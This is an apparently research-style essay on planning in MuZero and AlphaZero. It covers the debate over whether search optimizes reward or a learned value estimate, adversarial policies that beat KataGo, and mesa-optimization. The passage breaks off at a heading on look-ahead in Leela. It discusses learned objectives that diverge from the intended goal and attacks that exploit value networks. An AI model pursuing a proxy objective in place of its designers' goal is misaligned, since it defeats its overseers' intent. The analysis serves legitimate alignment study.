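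In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because if the model underestimates a better policy, a deeper search will not find it.

He and colleagues then tested planning directly by giving every action the same prior, so that the search explored freely. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. Free search partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's priors and ran enough simulations, search beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. A further measurement in Cart Pole supports the explanation, because the model made smaller errors on the action sequences that the search explored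 with learned priors than on those it explored with equal priors.

These tests understate what the complete program can do because they leave out MuZero's value network. With it, search outperformed the policy network in all three tasks throughout training. But the tests do show that the priors in MuZero keep the search in the region where the model is accurate, as well as saving time as they do in AlphaZero. AlphaZero doesn't need them for accuracy, since a search with equal priors and unlimited simulations would still compute the correct position after every move. He et al. speculate that the main benefit of MuZero's model may be to give the network a richer internal representation from which to predict values and policies.

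Guei and colleagues asked how MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. They decoded its hidden states into pictures, which confirmed that the states deteriorate with each imagined move. The boards in Go and Gomoku became blurry after about 20 moves. Atari screens deteriorated sooner, mostly beyond the five steps that training covers, and small moving objects such as Pong's ball deteriorated most. But the search compares averages of many values, and in Go the error of an average over 15 or 30 successive positions was much smaller than the error of a single estimate, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out.

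Guei and colleagues also give a formal version of this argument. If each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the average error shrinks to zero as simulations accumulate, the search still converges on the best move. They found that this condition does not always hold. In Gomoku the errors levelled off at around 0.2, and in Pong averaging made no difference because the estimates were consistently too high or too low. With more simulations, play improved in the two board games, stayed the same in Pong, and got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the number reached the thousands.

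Their agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained with only 16 to 18 simulations per move. The decoder also pushed the hidden states to resemble boards and screens during training, which nothing in the original MuZero does. But it had little effect on play, and Hamrick and colleagues had also found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations did little to change the role of planning.

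### How much of the objective is still external

MuZero's designers still decide what counts as success. The environment provides wins, losses and points, and training uses them as targets. Programmers also wrote the search, including the rule that favors moves with higher average values. However, the scoring inside the search tree is now entirely learned.

| What the search uses | AlphaZero | MuZero |
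|---|---|---|
| Rules for choosing moves and averaging values | Code | Code |
| Legal moves at the root | Code | Code |
| Legal moves deeper in the tree | Code | Learned |
| Position after a move | Code | Learned |
| Rewards during play | None | Learned (Atari only) |
| Value of an unfinished game | Learned | Learned |
| Value of a finished game | Code | Learned |

Suppose the designers froze the weights of both programs after training and then reversed the scoring rule of chess, so that the side giving checkmate lost. AlphaZero would play its openings much as before, because its search would rarely reach the end of a game. Near the end, its simulator would score each checkmate under the new rule, and the search would begin to avoid giving mate. MuZero would still play for mate in every position, because its search never uses the scoring rule. The new rule could affect its play only after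 further training.

The same dependence on training applies to rewards the agent has never encountered. If AlphaZero's search reached a type of checkmate that had never occurred in its training games, the simulator would still score it correctly, whereas MuZero's network would have to generalize from other positions. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even the first points require a long series of correct actions, MuZero averaged 0 points, compared with 4,753 for human testers. Learning methods of the time could score in the game, since the model-free agent R2D2 averaged 2,061. MuZero most likely failed because it hardly ever reached a reward in training. Its network would then have had almost no data showing where the points were, and its search had no other source of that information.

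## Does the search pursue the game result or the network's estimate of it?

MuZero's search compares only the network's outputs, while AlphaZero's also uses the simulator's scores whenever it reaches the end of a game. People who accept these facts still disagree about what the programs optimize. Some say that AlphaZero optimizes the game result and uses its network as a shortcut. Others say that it optimizes a learned estimate, which training has pushed towards the game result. Alex Turner, Gwern and Steven Byrnes argued about this mostly in comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI safety.

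### Three readings of AlphaZero

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally don't aim at reward. Reward determines how training changes the agent. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. The robot becomes disposed to put trash away but may not care about the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded. The robot would qualify if it reliably pressed the button itself instead of putting the trash away.

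Turner also discusses convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a value estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states, so a large reward in one state eventually affects choices in all the others. Turner objects that real agents don't try everything. A person who never takes a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly based on the rewards its actions brought. AlphaZero uses a different method, so the essay alone doesn't answer the question for AlphaZero.

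In the comment threads, Turner applied the same lesson to AlphaZero. Its network is a leaf evaluator, which scores the positions where simulations stop, and the search uses those scores. Turner argues that because most of the optimization depends on this evaluator, the trained program may optimize something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He accepts that a search would optimize reward if it scored its leaves with the reward itself.

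*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, names Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, as Turner's opponent. Gwern argues that if MCTS runs for long enough, the tree grows into the complete game tree, every leaf carries its true score, and the network's errors no longer affect the result. On this view the network is a cache, a store of earlier results that saves recomputing them, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. Gwern also points out that MCTS programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take large risks when they are behind. A program that valued captures for their own sake would have no reason to play this way.

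Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says that AlphaZero's planning aims at its learned value function. When choosing a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and uses this function to evaluate them, except in the rare cases where the game is about to end. The function may approach the true reward over time, but Byrnes says this depends on the algorithm and the environment. He doubts it would happen for a general AI acting in the world, where conditions change, there are too many possible actions to explore, and some actions are irreversible.

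Turner (2024) wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that nobody had yet used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. One commenter replied that AlphaGo-style agents combine direct optimization, which searches for a good action from scratch each time, with amortized optimization, in which a network reproduces what earlier searches found. Another commenter described DeepMind's programs as using MCTS to maximize an approximate value function. That description is probably the closest of these to the code.

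Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who answered the LessWrong question, expects capable agents that plan with a model to optimize for reward, and more strictly as they become more capable. He bases this on how people make important decisions, by imagining outcomes and roughly adding up the reward they predict from each. But predicted reward is a learned estimate, so Herd's account of the mechanism resembles Byrnes's, though his conclusion is closer to Gwern's. He says his answer rests on theory, not experiments.

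Turner and Gwern agree on how AlphaZero works, and their dispute is partly about wording. Gwern describes the search by what it would compute with unlimited time, while Turner describes it by what it computes in the time it has. How much this difference matters depends on how far apart those two results are.

### What the convergence argument needs

Gwern is right about the limit in AlphaZero's case. Suppose one move is truly worse than another by an amount Δ. Under the PUCT rule, the search keeps returning to the worse move until its exploration bonus has shrunk to about Δ. This gives

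N(s, worse) ≈ C · P(s, worse) · √N(s) / Δ

In the mate example above, the search found that move B wins (+1), while A was worth 0.3, so Δ was 0.7. With C = 2.5 and a prior of 0.8, the formula gives A about 81 of 800 visits, or 10%. With 80,000 simulations, it gives A about 810, or 1%. As the share of visits to worse moves shrinks towards zero, the average value of a position approaches the value of its best move. This happens first in positions one move from the end of the game, then in positions two moves from the end, and so on up to the root. The network's first estimate of each position remains in the average, but its weight shrinks as more values are added.

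The argument requires every legal move to have a prior above zero, because the search never explores a move whose bonus is always zero. The model must also return the correct position after each move, and terminal nodes must carry their true scores. AlphaZero meets these conditions, but its search is far too short to reach the ends of the relevant lines, which the argument also requires. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so examining every move and every reply takes over 1,200 simulations, while each search in training ran 800. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of about 10^172 possible positions for Go. At ten million positions an hour, a computer would need 10^165 hours to visit each of them once.

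### A win too deep to find

To see what happens short of the limit, suppose that B in the mate example still wins by force, but mate comes on the player's twentieth move instead of the second. The policy network again gives A a prior of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the value network rates the positions after them at +0.3 and −0.1. The mating line is 39 half-moves long, counting B. If every move in the line is forced, each simulation through B searches one half-move further, so the search needs 39 visits to B to reach the mate.

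With B's average staying at −0.1, only 29 of the 800 simulations go through B. The search stops ten half-moves short of the mate, and the program plays A. The search would need about 1,275 simulations to reach the mate and about 2,470 for B to overtake A in visits. If the network had rated the positions along the line at +0.8, the search would have visited B often enough to reach the mate easily. An estimate that is too low is more likely to go uncorrected than one that is too high, because it keeps away the simulations that may expose the error.

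In real positions, the moves are rarely all forced. If the opponent has two reasonable replies at each turn, the winning plan branches into 2^19, or about 524,000, different lines. A search that spread its 800 simulations evenly over these replies would look no further than about 16 half-moves ahead, so it would never reach the end of a game. The table shows how the search would divide its visits if the network gave the same estimate to every position after B.

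| Network's estimate after B | True result after B | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Win | 771 | 29 | A |
| −0.1 | Loss | 771 | 29 | A |
| +0.8 | Win | about 110 | about 690 | B |
| +0.8 | Loss | about 110 | about 690 | B |

The choice of move depends on the network's estimate of the result rather than on the true result. AlphaZero therefore only partly fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. Under the reversed scoring rule described above, it would play for the reversed reward near the end of the game but keep playing for ordinary wins before that.

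### Convergence through training

Gwern's second argument, which doesn't depend on long searches, is that the network's estimates derive from game results and training keeps correcting them. AlphaZero's loss function partly supports this. For a position that occurs in many games, the estimate v that minimizes the squared error (z − v)² is the average of the results z of those games.

The value network learns to predict the average result of the games the program actually played, and AlphaZero chose some of its training moves at random. Suppose only one move wins in a certain position and all others lose. If the program played the winning move in 60% of its training games, won those games and lost the rest, the network would learn to output 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, although the position is worth +1 with best play. Training also does little to correct estimates for kinds of positions that neither side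 ever enters.

Board games are still close to the best case for Gwern's argument. The rules never change, losing a game does no harm, and the program can play millions more. Chess has too many positions to explore them all, but the other two difficulties that Byrnes raises are not serious there.

The argument from long searches fails for MuZero because its search tree contains no true scores. Even with unlimited simulations, the search would at most find the best move according to its learned model and values. Guei and colleagues found that errors in those values don't always average out, and the breadth-first experiments showed that more thorough search can do harm. The comparison with a cache also fits MuZero less well, because a program can discard a cache and recompute its contents from the original source, but MuZero has only the network during play. Only the argument from training remains,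 and Byrnes's description of the planner applies without the exception he makes for the end of the game.

### Contradictions between policy and value

If the network stored the results of one consistent search, the move its policy output preferred would lead to the position its value output rated highest. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that the two outputs often contradict each other in AlphaZero. It also reports that the value output can be inconsistent across symmetric positions. In Connect Four, for example, a position and its mirror image are equally good, but a network may rate them differently.

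The loss function allows such contradictions because it gives the policy and the value different targets and has no term that penalizes disagreement between them. More data alone doesn't remove the problem. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a later account of the same work, reports that a variant called AlphaZero Random observed all game states directly and still showed a high level of disagreement.

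VISA-VIS, the proposed remedy, selects moves by a new rule that takes the value estimates into account, and it adds training data built from symmetric positions. It halved the disagreement between policy and value compared with AlphaZero and made the value estimates more accurate. Its policy network also played much better than AlphaZero's when both played without search, though still not perfectly.

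AlphaZero can play optimally despite both faults because search compensates for them. This supports Gwern, since the full program played better than either network output could have alone. But Connect Four ends after at most 42 moves, so the search can often reach finished games and use their true scores. It can do this far less often in Go.

### Opponents that exploit the estimate

Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. This adversary trained in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary never became good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

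When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of their games by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if a human player would consider those stones lost. KataGo passed in positions where it was behind under these rules, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to this adversary, but it lost 88% when the adversary used a search that simulated KataGo's own and took much more compute. Two passes put a terminal node only two moves below the root, which may be why so little search helped. After the researchers added a hard-coded rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

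The researchers trained a second adversary against this protected version. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. Search helped much less against this attack. The table gives results for the original network without the passing rule, then for later networks trained on examples of the attack. The researchers retrained the adversary after each new defence, so the rows don't all involve the same opponent.

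| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest network of 2022 | No search | 100% |
| Strongest network of 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Strongest network of 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| Strongest network of 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attacker's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, as expected from Gwern's argument, but it falls slowly. KataGo still lost 72% of the games when its search was increased about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, although Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two highest settings. Ten million visits took more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but isn't a practical defence against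 this attack.

During most of these games, KataGo's value network predicted a win with over 99% confidence. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The capture decides the game but doesn't end it, so the simulator doesn't return a score at that point. The search can detect the danger only by playing out the capture in its tree, and it is unlikely to explore that line while the network rates the group as safe.

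AlphaZero seems to have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent attack by Timbers et al. that won 90% of games against an AlphaZero replica using its network alone, and 65% when the replica used a search of 800 visits. Wang and colleagues' own ring attack occasionally beat two other Go programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

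KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, and won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games, as shown in the table. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two more rounds. A retrained adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games, and KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to its training in February 2024. Another retrained adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. Training had removed particular versions of the error but left the general weakness, which counts against the assumption that continued training will correct the estimates everywhere that matters.

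### An inaccurate estimate or a different goal

None of this shows that KataGo had a goal other than winning. A program can make the same losing move because it misjudges who is winning or because it has a different goal. For a value network, the difference is whether its output tracks the chance of winning, with errors, or something that usually accompanies winning, such as having more pieces. The search maximizes the output in both cases.

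KataGo's losses seem to come from misjudging its chances of winning. Its estimate of those chances fell sharply once the loss became visible, whereas a network that valued large groups for their own sake would probably rate the position highly as long as the group stood, even when the game was clearly lost. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and open in the other. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and training on examples of the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that KataGo misreads a particular shape, though the researchers present it as a lead for further work.

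KataGo's extra outputs allow a more direct test. Besides a policy and a value, its network predicts which player will own each point of the board. This prediction speeds up training but is not used to choose moves. Suppose the value output is high in a position where KataGo is about to lose a large group. If the ownership output shows the group as safe, the network's prediction for the group is wrong. If the ownership output correctly shows the group as lost, the value output does not reflect information that the network has. A single case might only mean that the network is badly connected. The same pattern in many unrelated positions, always in favour of the same feature, would be evidence that the value output tracks that feature instead of winning.

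Retraining cannot show whether the network estimates wins badly or tracks captures instead. More games from the troublesome positions would correct a bad estimate, but they would also push a network that tracked captures towards tracking wins, because the training target is the game result in both cases. Watching AlphaZero near the end of a game doesn't help either, since the simulator's scores override the network's output there, whatever that output tracks.

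AlphaGo Zero's greedy capturing after three hours of training is harder to interpret. It was playing against an equally weak copy of itself, so capturing stones may well have been a good way to win. Its value network could then have been fairly accurate about those games but badly wrong about games between strong players. Testing whether the network's value output tracked captures themselves, rather than the chance of winning, would require giving that early network positions in which capturing stones loses even against a weak opponent, and checking whether the output still rose with each capture.

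## Does hard-coded search reduce the pressure to learn an optimizer?

Even a value network that tracked captures would only evaluate positions, and the hard-coded search would still choose the moves. A network would be a mesa-optimizer if it compared possible moves inside its own layers, using an objective it had learned. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this is less likely when the architecture includes a relevant search such as MCTS, which "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers by reducing the need for optimization" beyond what programmers had built in.

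This claim is cautious, and the paper gives no experiment or calculation to support it. It also concerns only whether a mesa-optimizer appears. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the 2019 forum version of this part of the paper, asked how hard-coding search would help if the danger comes from a wrong objective. The answer was that it might prevent mesa-optimization entirely, not that it would improve the objective of a mesa-optimizer that still appeared.

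### Why chess rewards search

Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum amount of optimization. They measure it in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so ten bits narrow about a thousand candidates to one. Training can supply this optimization in advance by selecting weights, or the trained network can supply it at run time by selecting actions. Hubinger and colleagues expect most networks to consist of finely tuned heuristics, rules of thumb that map inputs to outputs without comparing options, because developers typically used far more computing power to train a network than to run it.

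A few simple heuristics are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe. In chess, shogi and Go, most positions a player faces are new. A heuristic has to work in every position where the network applies it, whereas a search only has to find a good move in the current position.

Search is also a compact way to store a complicated policy. A table of the right move for every chess position would be impossibly large, but a short procedure for trying moves and replies works in every position. Training tends to favour simple functions, partly because a network has limited room for complicated ones. In the paper's example, a list of every turn through one long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a search algorithm even from that one maze.

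The paper infers that a model-free agent such as DQN would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well with reasonable computing power. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* disagreed and expected that a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of play. Another commenter answered with an artificial game. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides the winner. A search can try all 1,024 sequences, but there is no visible pattern for a heuristic to use. The first commenter then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but could not define them. In chess, familiar patterns are enough for many positions, but some can only be solved by calculation.

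### A toy model of learned search

Hubinger and colleagues express the argument about varied positions in a small model. An environment consists of N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total optimization power of P bits. It can spend part of this on building a network that searches, and f(x) is the price of a network that applies x bits of search to whatever task it faces. Training spends the rest on tuning heuristics and has to divide it among the N kinds of task. The best amount of learned search is

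x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

where f(x) cannot exceed P. The first term is divided by N because tuning for one kind of task is useless for the others. The second term is not, because the network searches only on the task in front of it.

The paper does not specify f. Suppose that P is 1,000 bits, f(x) = x², and there are 40 kinds of task. Without learned search, each task gets 1,000 / 40 = 25 bits. With x = 20, learning the search uses 400 bits of training, which leaves 600 / 40 = 15 bits of tuning for each task. Each task also gets 20 bits from the search, for a total of 35. This is the maximum, because any further search would take away more bits of tuning than it adds.

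| Kinds of task (N) | Best amount of learned search (x*) | Total bits per task | Total without learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 (all that training can afford) | 31.6 | 10 |

Learned search adds little when there are few kinds of task and takes over completely when there are many.

N is hard to determine for chess. The paper acknowledges that its definition is vague, and chess positions clearly don't each need a separate policy, because a network that has learned to spot a knight fork can use that skill in millions of them. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised a similar problem with GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. The amount of optimization needed to learn a search, f(x), may also depend on the environment. Another commenter objected that a good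 search needs knowledge of its domain, so f(x) cannot be the same everywhere. A coauthor of the paper agreed that f(x) varies, but suspected that environments differ more in how much optimization they require.

### Adding hard-coded search to the model

Hubinger and colleagues don't include hard-coded search in this model, so the following extension is not theirs. If hard-coded search contributes h bits to every task, the total becomes (P − f(x)) / N + x + h. Because h doesn't depend on x, the best x does not change. With 40 kinds of task and h = 20, the total rises from 35 to 55 bits, and the best amount of learned search is still 20. In this model, then, a strong hard-coded search does not push training toward less learned search, so the 2019 claim needs a further assumption.

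Hard-coded search can reduce the pressure to learn an optimizer if total search has diminishing returns and learned search carries a penalty. Each additional bit of learned search then adds less strength to a program that already searches well, while its penalty stays the same. For example, if the score is 65 times the natural logarithm of total search in bits, minus 1 for each bit of learned search, 20 bits of hard-coded search reduce the best amount of learned search from 10 bits to 4.8. Neither assumption is enough by itself. With diminishing returns alone, playing strength is still highest where total search is highest. With only a penalty of an extra quarter of a bit for each bit of learned search, the best amount falls from 20 bits to 15 with or without hard-coded search.

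Performance may also have a ceiling. If 30 bits are enough for perfect play, a network without hard-coded search needs at least 5.9 bits of learned search, while one with 20 bits of hard-coded search needs none. Extra learned search does not lower the second network's score, however, so removing it requires training to favor simpler or faster networks.

For chess, the most plausible assumption may be that learned and hard-coded search partly duplicate each other. Suppose that only their total matters, with the first bit of search worth a full bit, the thirtieth worth half, and any beyond the sixtieth worth nothing. With x bits of learned search and h bits of hard-coded search, one more learned bit gains 1 − (x + h) / 60 and loses x / 20 in tuning. The gain and loss are equal at x* = (60 − h) / 4, so 20 bits of hard-coded search lower the best amount of learned search from 15 bits to 10, and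 60 bits lower it to zero.

| Assumption (N = 40) | x* without hard-coded search | x* with h = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits simply add up | 20 | 20 |
| Diminishing returns on the total | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of 0.25 per bit of learned search | 15 | 15 |
| Diminishing returns and a cost | 10 | 4.8 |
| Ceiling at 30 bits, smallest sufficient amount | 5.9 | 0 |
| Learned and hard-coded search do the same work | 15 | 10 |

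The two kinds of search might instead strengthen each other. In the earlier example of a win too deep to find, the network's low estimates kept the search away from the winning line. A network that could look several moves ahead from those positions would have detected the win sooner and drawn the search towards it. Learned look-ahead would then be more useful with a hard-coded search than without one, contrary to the 2019 claim.

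### What AlphaZero's training rewards

All these versions of the model assume that training selects the network by how well the complete program plays, but AlphaZero's loss measures the error in the network's own outputs, before any search has improved them. In the mate example, the search found the winning move, but this did not reduce the network's loss for preferring the other one.

The claim fits some other designs better, such as TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues mention. This agent runs a tree search over learned states as part of computing the value of each action. Its training loss is computed from values that have already passed through the search, so the search's contribution counts towards the network's score.

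Search makes the network's task harder in AlphaZero, because distillation trains the network to match the search's output in one pass. In a quiet position, the network may only need to recognize the kind of move that usually works. When a particular sequence of moves changes which move the search favors, the network can match the result only by recognizing a pattern that goes with such sequences or by working out part of the sequence itself. Learned look-ahead would reduce the loss in these cases. The targets also become harder to match as the search improves.

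Distillation also lets look-ahead develop gradually. A network that looks only one move ahead already matches the search better than one with no look-ahead wherever there is a mate in one, and a network that also considers the opponent's reply matches it better still. Training can reward each of these steps, at least if the network can take them separately. This matters because gradient descent makes small changes, and the paper points out that a learned optimizer may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

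Training puts similar pressure on the value network. In a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Byrnes argued that AlphaGo's MCTS is an optimizer built by people, so the term "mesa-optimizer" doesn't apply to it. He couldn't rule out a second planner hidden within each pass through the network, but he suspected there was none, because the program already had a planner and the network therefore had "no incentive" to become one. He also doubted that a ResNet, which has a fixed stack of layers, could do anything so complicated. Another commenter replied that a value network trained to predict the outcome of games guided by MCTS seems more likely to do some search of its own, and Byrnes answered that this was probably right.

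AlphaZero's value network is trained this way. The result of a training game depends on what both players' searches find after the position being evaluated, so the network has to account for some of those findings in advance to predict the result accurately. But Byrnes conceded only the point about incentives, and his doubt about what such a network can compute remains.

### What a single pass can compute

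AlphaZero's search calls the network up to 800 times in succession and uses earlier answers to decide where to look next. The network itself has a fixed number of layers, too few for hundreds of steps that each depend on the one before. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to work against mesa-optimizers, because training will then tend to work out useful heuristics in advance. They also offer a speculative conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. But a fixed depth is a weaker restriction. Layers can process many squares and several candidate moves in parallel, leaving room to look a few moves ahead, and researchers have since found evidence of this in a chess network.

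AlphaZero's network also has no memory between calls and sees only the position it has to evaluate. According to the paper, memory is likely to favour mesa-optimization because a system that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. MuZero is less restricted because its hidden state passes from one call to the next and could in principle carry part of a calculation along with the description of the position.

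A network that looks ahead also needs a model of which moves are possible and what they lead to, as a commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out. AlphaZero's search gets this information from the simulator, but its network would have to learn it separately, which makes search harder to learn. MuZero's training already teaches the network how moves change the position, so it would have less left to learn before it could look ahead.

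These limits restrict how closely the network can match the search, though training still rewards it for doing so. They may explain why removing the search hurts AlphaZero's play even if training has converged, a puzzle raised in *The unreasonable feasibility of playing chess under the influence*. The essay treats AlphaZero's training as alternating between amplification, in which search strengthens the network, and distillation. It reports that the program lost about 40% of its Go rating when it played from the network alone, which still left it close to a human professional. (A commenter noted that the percentage means little because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary.) Another commenter answered that further distillation can leave a network unchanged while search still improves on its play. A network too small or too shallow to absorb more would behave this way, however strongly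 the loss favoured look-ahead.

The network can learn from the hard-coded search without learning to search. *Clarifying mesa optimization* compares such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics, many of them learned from years of calculating variations more slowly, rather than searching through a tree of variations. The same essay argues that current models probably do mesa-optimize, but in a messy way that mixes heuristics with search-like abilities. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* described a child who solves new logic puzzles by trial and error, gradually comes to see the solutions at once, and returns to trial and error when the puzzles get harder. In AlphaZero, the hard-coded search can do the trial and error at every stage, so the network could in principle learn only to see solutions at once.

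One of the paper's authors took a middle position in the same thread. He believed that AlphaZero without its search plays chess at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. He suspected that its policy network already did some search and would have to do more to match the full program. He was guessing, in 2019, without having looked inside the network. His view is compatible with the paper's claim only if the claim means that hard-coded search reduces learned search rather than eliminating it.

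### Is a learned value function already a mesa-objective?

AlphaZero's programmers wrote the search, but training produced most of the values that the search maximizes. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* asked whether a mesa-optimizer needs a learned search algorithm or whether a learned objective is enough. If a learned objective is enough, AlphaZero has a mesa-objective, and hard-coding its search could not have prevented that.

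Hubinger and colleagues write in the paper that hard-coded optimization may allow programmers to specify or train the mesa-objective directly, which implies that systems with hard-coded optimization have one. But one of them stated in the thread that such systems "aren't mesa-optimizers". If only a network that does its own searching can have a mesa-objective, AlphaZero's value function is not one. It still raises the same concern, because it guides a capable search and may be wrong in unfamiliar positions.

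AlphaZero's value function differs from a typical mesa-objective in how training shapes it. Training corrects a mesa-objective only through the behaviour it leads to, but it compares each of AlphaZero's value estimates directly with a game result. A value network that halved all its estimates would still rank positions in the same order, so selecting networks only by their moves would barely distinguish it from an accurate one. AlphaZero's loss would correct the error. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a model trained to predict reward, which training improves even where a bad prediction would have led to good behaviour.

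In the example of the button and the lamp, selection by behaviour cannot distinguish an agent that wants button presses from one that wants light. But a model that predicts the reward at each moment would make an error if it expected the reward at the press, because the reward comes ten seconds later, when the lamp comes on. Training provides this kind of correction to MuZero's reward predictions in Atari, but not to AlphaZero's value estimates, because they predict only the final result and a press that always leads to light should be valued as highly as the light.

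Training a network to make predictions still doesn't determine what it will do outside its training data. In mazes where every door is red, a model that predicts reward at doors and one that predicts reward at red things make the same predictions. The paper therefore says that a learned model of the base objective doesn't guarantee robust alignment.

One reply to the reader's question was that hard-coding the search at least gives programmers better access to the objective. They can train it towards a chosen target or force it into a certain form. If training had produced the search as well, they would first have to find which of the network's weights represented the objective. In AlphaZero, programmers know which output to look at, so they can read it for any position, compare it with the result under best play where that is known, or replace it with a different evaluator without changing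 the search.

The reply assumes, as its author noted, that the network doesn't also optimize for something internally. If the value output came from a hidden search, the output would still be easy to read, but the objective of that search would not. Even without a hidden search, AlphaZero's choices depend on the policy network's priors as well as the value output, because the priors influence which moves the hard-coded search examines.

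## Look-ahead found inside chess networks trained on search

Distillation rewards a network for looking ahead, but only examining trained networks can show whether they learned to do it. Their strength without search gives a first indication. In the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network alone, playing its most probable move. (A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means an expected score of about 91%.) The network alone was almost as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, rated 3,144, but it would hardly ever have beaten the full program.

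In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for chess and added their own network, which plays without search. They took positions from 10 million games between people, used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, and trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion estimates. A short program chooses each move by running the network once for every legal move and playing the one with the highest estimate.

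| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | 95.4% |
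| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The rows for a value network alone include one move of hard-coded look-ahead, because a program tries each legal move and picks the one leading to the position that the network rates worst for the opponent. In fast games on Lichess, a free chess site, the new network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also stayed about 400 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. Memorization cannot explain its play, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network could be choosing its moves using a large stock of patterns, some look-ahead, or both, but these results don't show which.

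### Why researchers study Leela

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and anyone can download its trained networks. With its search, Leela is among the strongest engines in the world. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives its rating in April 2026 as 3,444, compared with 3,652 for Stockfish, though these ratings are not comparable with those in the table above. Researchers can switch off the search and study the policy network alone. This network learned to match the visit counts of MCTS, so it should contain look-ahead if distillation produces look-ahead in any network.

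The Leela network in most of these studies is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Units called attention heads carry information from one square's list to another's. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Researchers can therefore ask whether the network also stores information about future moves in the activations of the squares where those moves would land.

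### Evidence that the network represents later moves

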